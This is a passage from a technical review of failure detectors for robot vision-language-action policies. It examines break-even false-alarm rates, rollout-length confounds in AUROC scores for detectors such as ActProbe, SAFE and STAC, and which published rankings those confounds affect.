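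*RESCUE* goes further than accuracy and asks whether acting on an alarm saves anything. Suppose every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. Stopping a doomed rollout early saves time, while a false alarm costs a reset and another attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

f* = (p × d × saving) / ((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of rollouts that fail and d is the share of failures caught. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of rollouts failed and the hand-movement monitor caught 88% of them, on average 87 steps before the limit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset, so those 87 steps are worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24. The break-even rate is then 1%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

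Using the monitor led to 0.084 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Stopping the robot at a fixed time, step 168, led to 0.004 more, with an interval that includes zero. A detector that recognized every failure at the first step would still have to limit false alarms to 2 to 3.3% of successes to match never intervening. FIPER flagged 35% of successes, although on different tasks.

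These results depend on the assumptions. Counting a reset as ten successful runs is a high penalty, but the monitor still did worse than never intervening when a reset counted as only two. The calculation omits damage from failures, and preventing that damage is often the main reason for having an alarm. Replacing the restart with a short scripted recovery reduced the added penalty by a factor of 3 to 13. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed more often, the hidden-state probe did better than never intervening in three of six tests.

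### ActProbe's first quarter

Huang and colleagues measured early detection by the AUROC of the highest score "within the first q fraction of each rollout", with q set to one quarter. Taken literally, this still gives longer rollouts more steps. In the eight-rollout example, a quarter of a successful rollout is 2.5 to 5 steps, and a quarter of a failed one is about 10. A clock's highest value in that quarter is proportional to the rollout's length, so the clock would still get an AUROC of 1.0.

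Rollout length can affect ActProbe more directly than most detectors because elapsed time is one of its inputs. Its first-quarter AUROC on unseen tasks was nevertheless only 73.8 for OpenVLA and 76.3 for GR00T, so its score can't be rising steadily with time from the start. This is probably because every step number in the training data appears in both successful and failed rollouts until the first successful ones end, so elapsed time up to that point doesn't help the probe predict the outcome.

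Unequal lengths also help ActProbe's competitors. SAFE-MLP sums its outputs, so extra steps raise its score directly, and any score that takes a maximum has more chances of a high value. Unequal lengths could therefore have widened or narrowed ActProbe's nine-point lead over SAFE-MLP. A simple check would be to give all rollouts of a task the same number of steps and retrain the probe without its clock input. VLA-Scope's comparison at fixed steps already covers the first part, and ActProbe's lead was small in that comparison.

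### How much weight the audits can bear

A detector can fairly use elapsed time because it is always available to the robot, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A timer is also sensible to install, since it takes no real effort to add. It is therefore reasonable to expect a detector to add something beyond what a timer provides, but most of the earlier comparisons never included one.

Much of the evidence in *EgoOddball* is exploratory. The team planned the ranking comparisons after seeing earlier results, and didn't correct for the many tasks, scores and time points tested. The main intervals also hold the calibration rollouts fixed. Resampling them too widened the typical interval for STAC's balanced accuracy from 0.19 to 0.27.

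The audit's most important gap is that it reran only the fixed token scores, not the trained probes from *SAFE*. The 0.843 reference measures how much credit a probe could get for recognizing tasks, not how much the published probes got. *RESCUE* tested its own *SAFE*-style probes, which did pass the early cut.

### Which rankings are affected

| Comparison | Protection against length | Status |
|---|---|---|
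| Sentinel, PushT and PushChair | None | STAC doesn't clearly beat a clock |
| Sentinel, Close Box | None | Not audited |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation | None in the accuracy metrics | Not audited, no released rollouts |
| FIPER | TWA, partly | Order by balanced accuracy is unreliable |
| *SAFE*, simulation | Rollouts cut to equal length | Task mix remains, probes not rerun |
| *SAFE*, real Franka arm | Equal lengths and balanced outcomes | Neither shortcut applies |
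| ActProbe, simulation | First quarter of each rollout | Length remains, not audited |
| VLA-FAIL, real robots | Rollouts continue after success | Length can't help |
| VLA-Scope | Same step for every rollout | Length can't help |

The Close Box result is the most important one not audited, because it is the clearest case of embedding scores failing on harmless changes. Rollout length can't explain why the policy-encoder score raises alarms very early on resized boxes, but it could explain part of STAC's success on them.

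Ahmed and colleagues also end simulated rollouts when the robot reaches the goal, so rollout length may contribute to the AUROC of 0.99 for both of their monitors. Because both monitors use the same rollouts, the comparison between named features and full hidden states is less vulnerable to this effect than the AUROCs themselves. No audit has rerun PFD, VFD or VLA-FAIL's simulated comparison alongside a baseline that uses only elapsed time.
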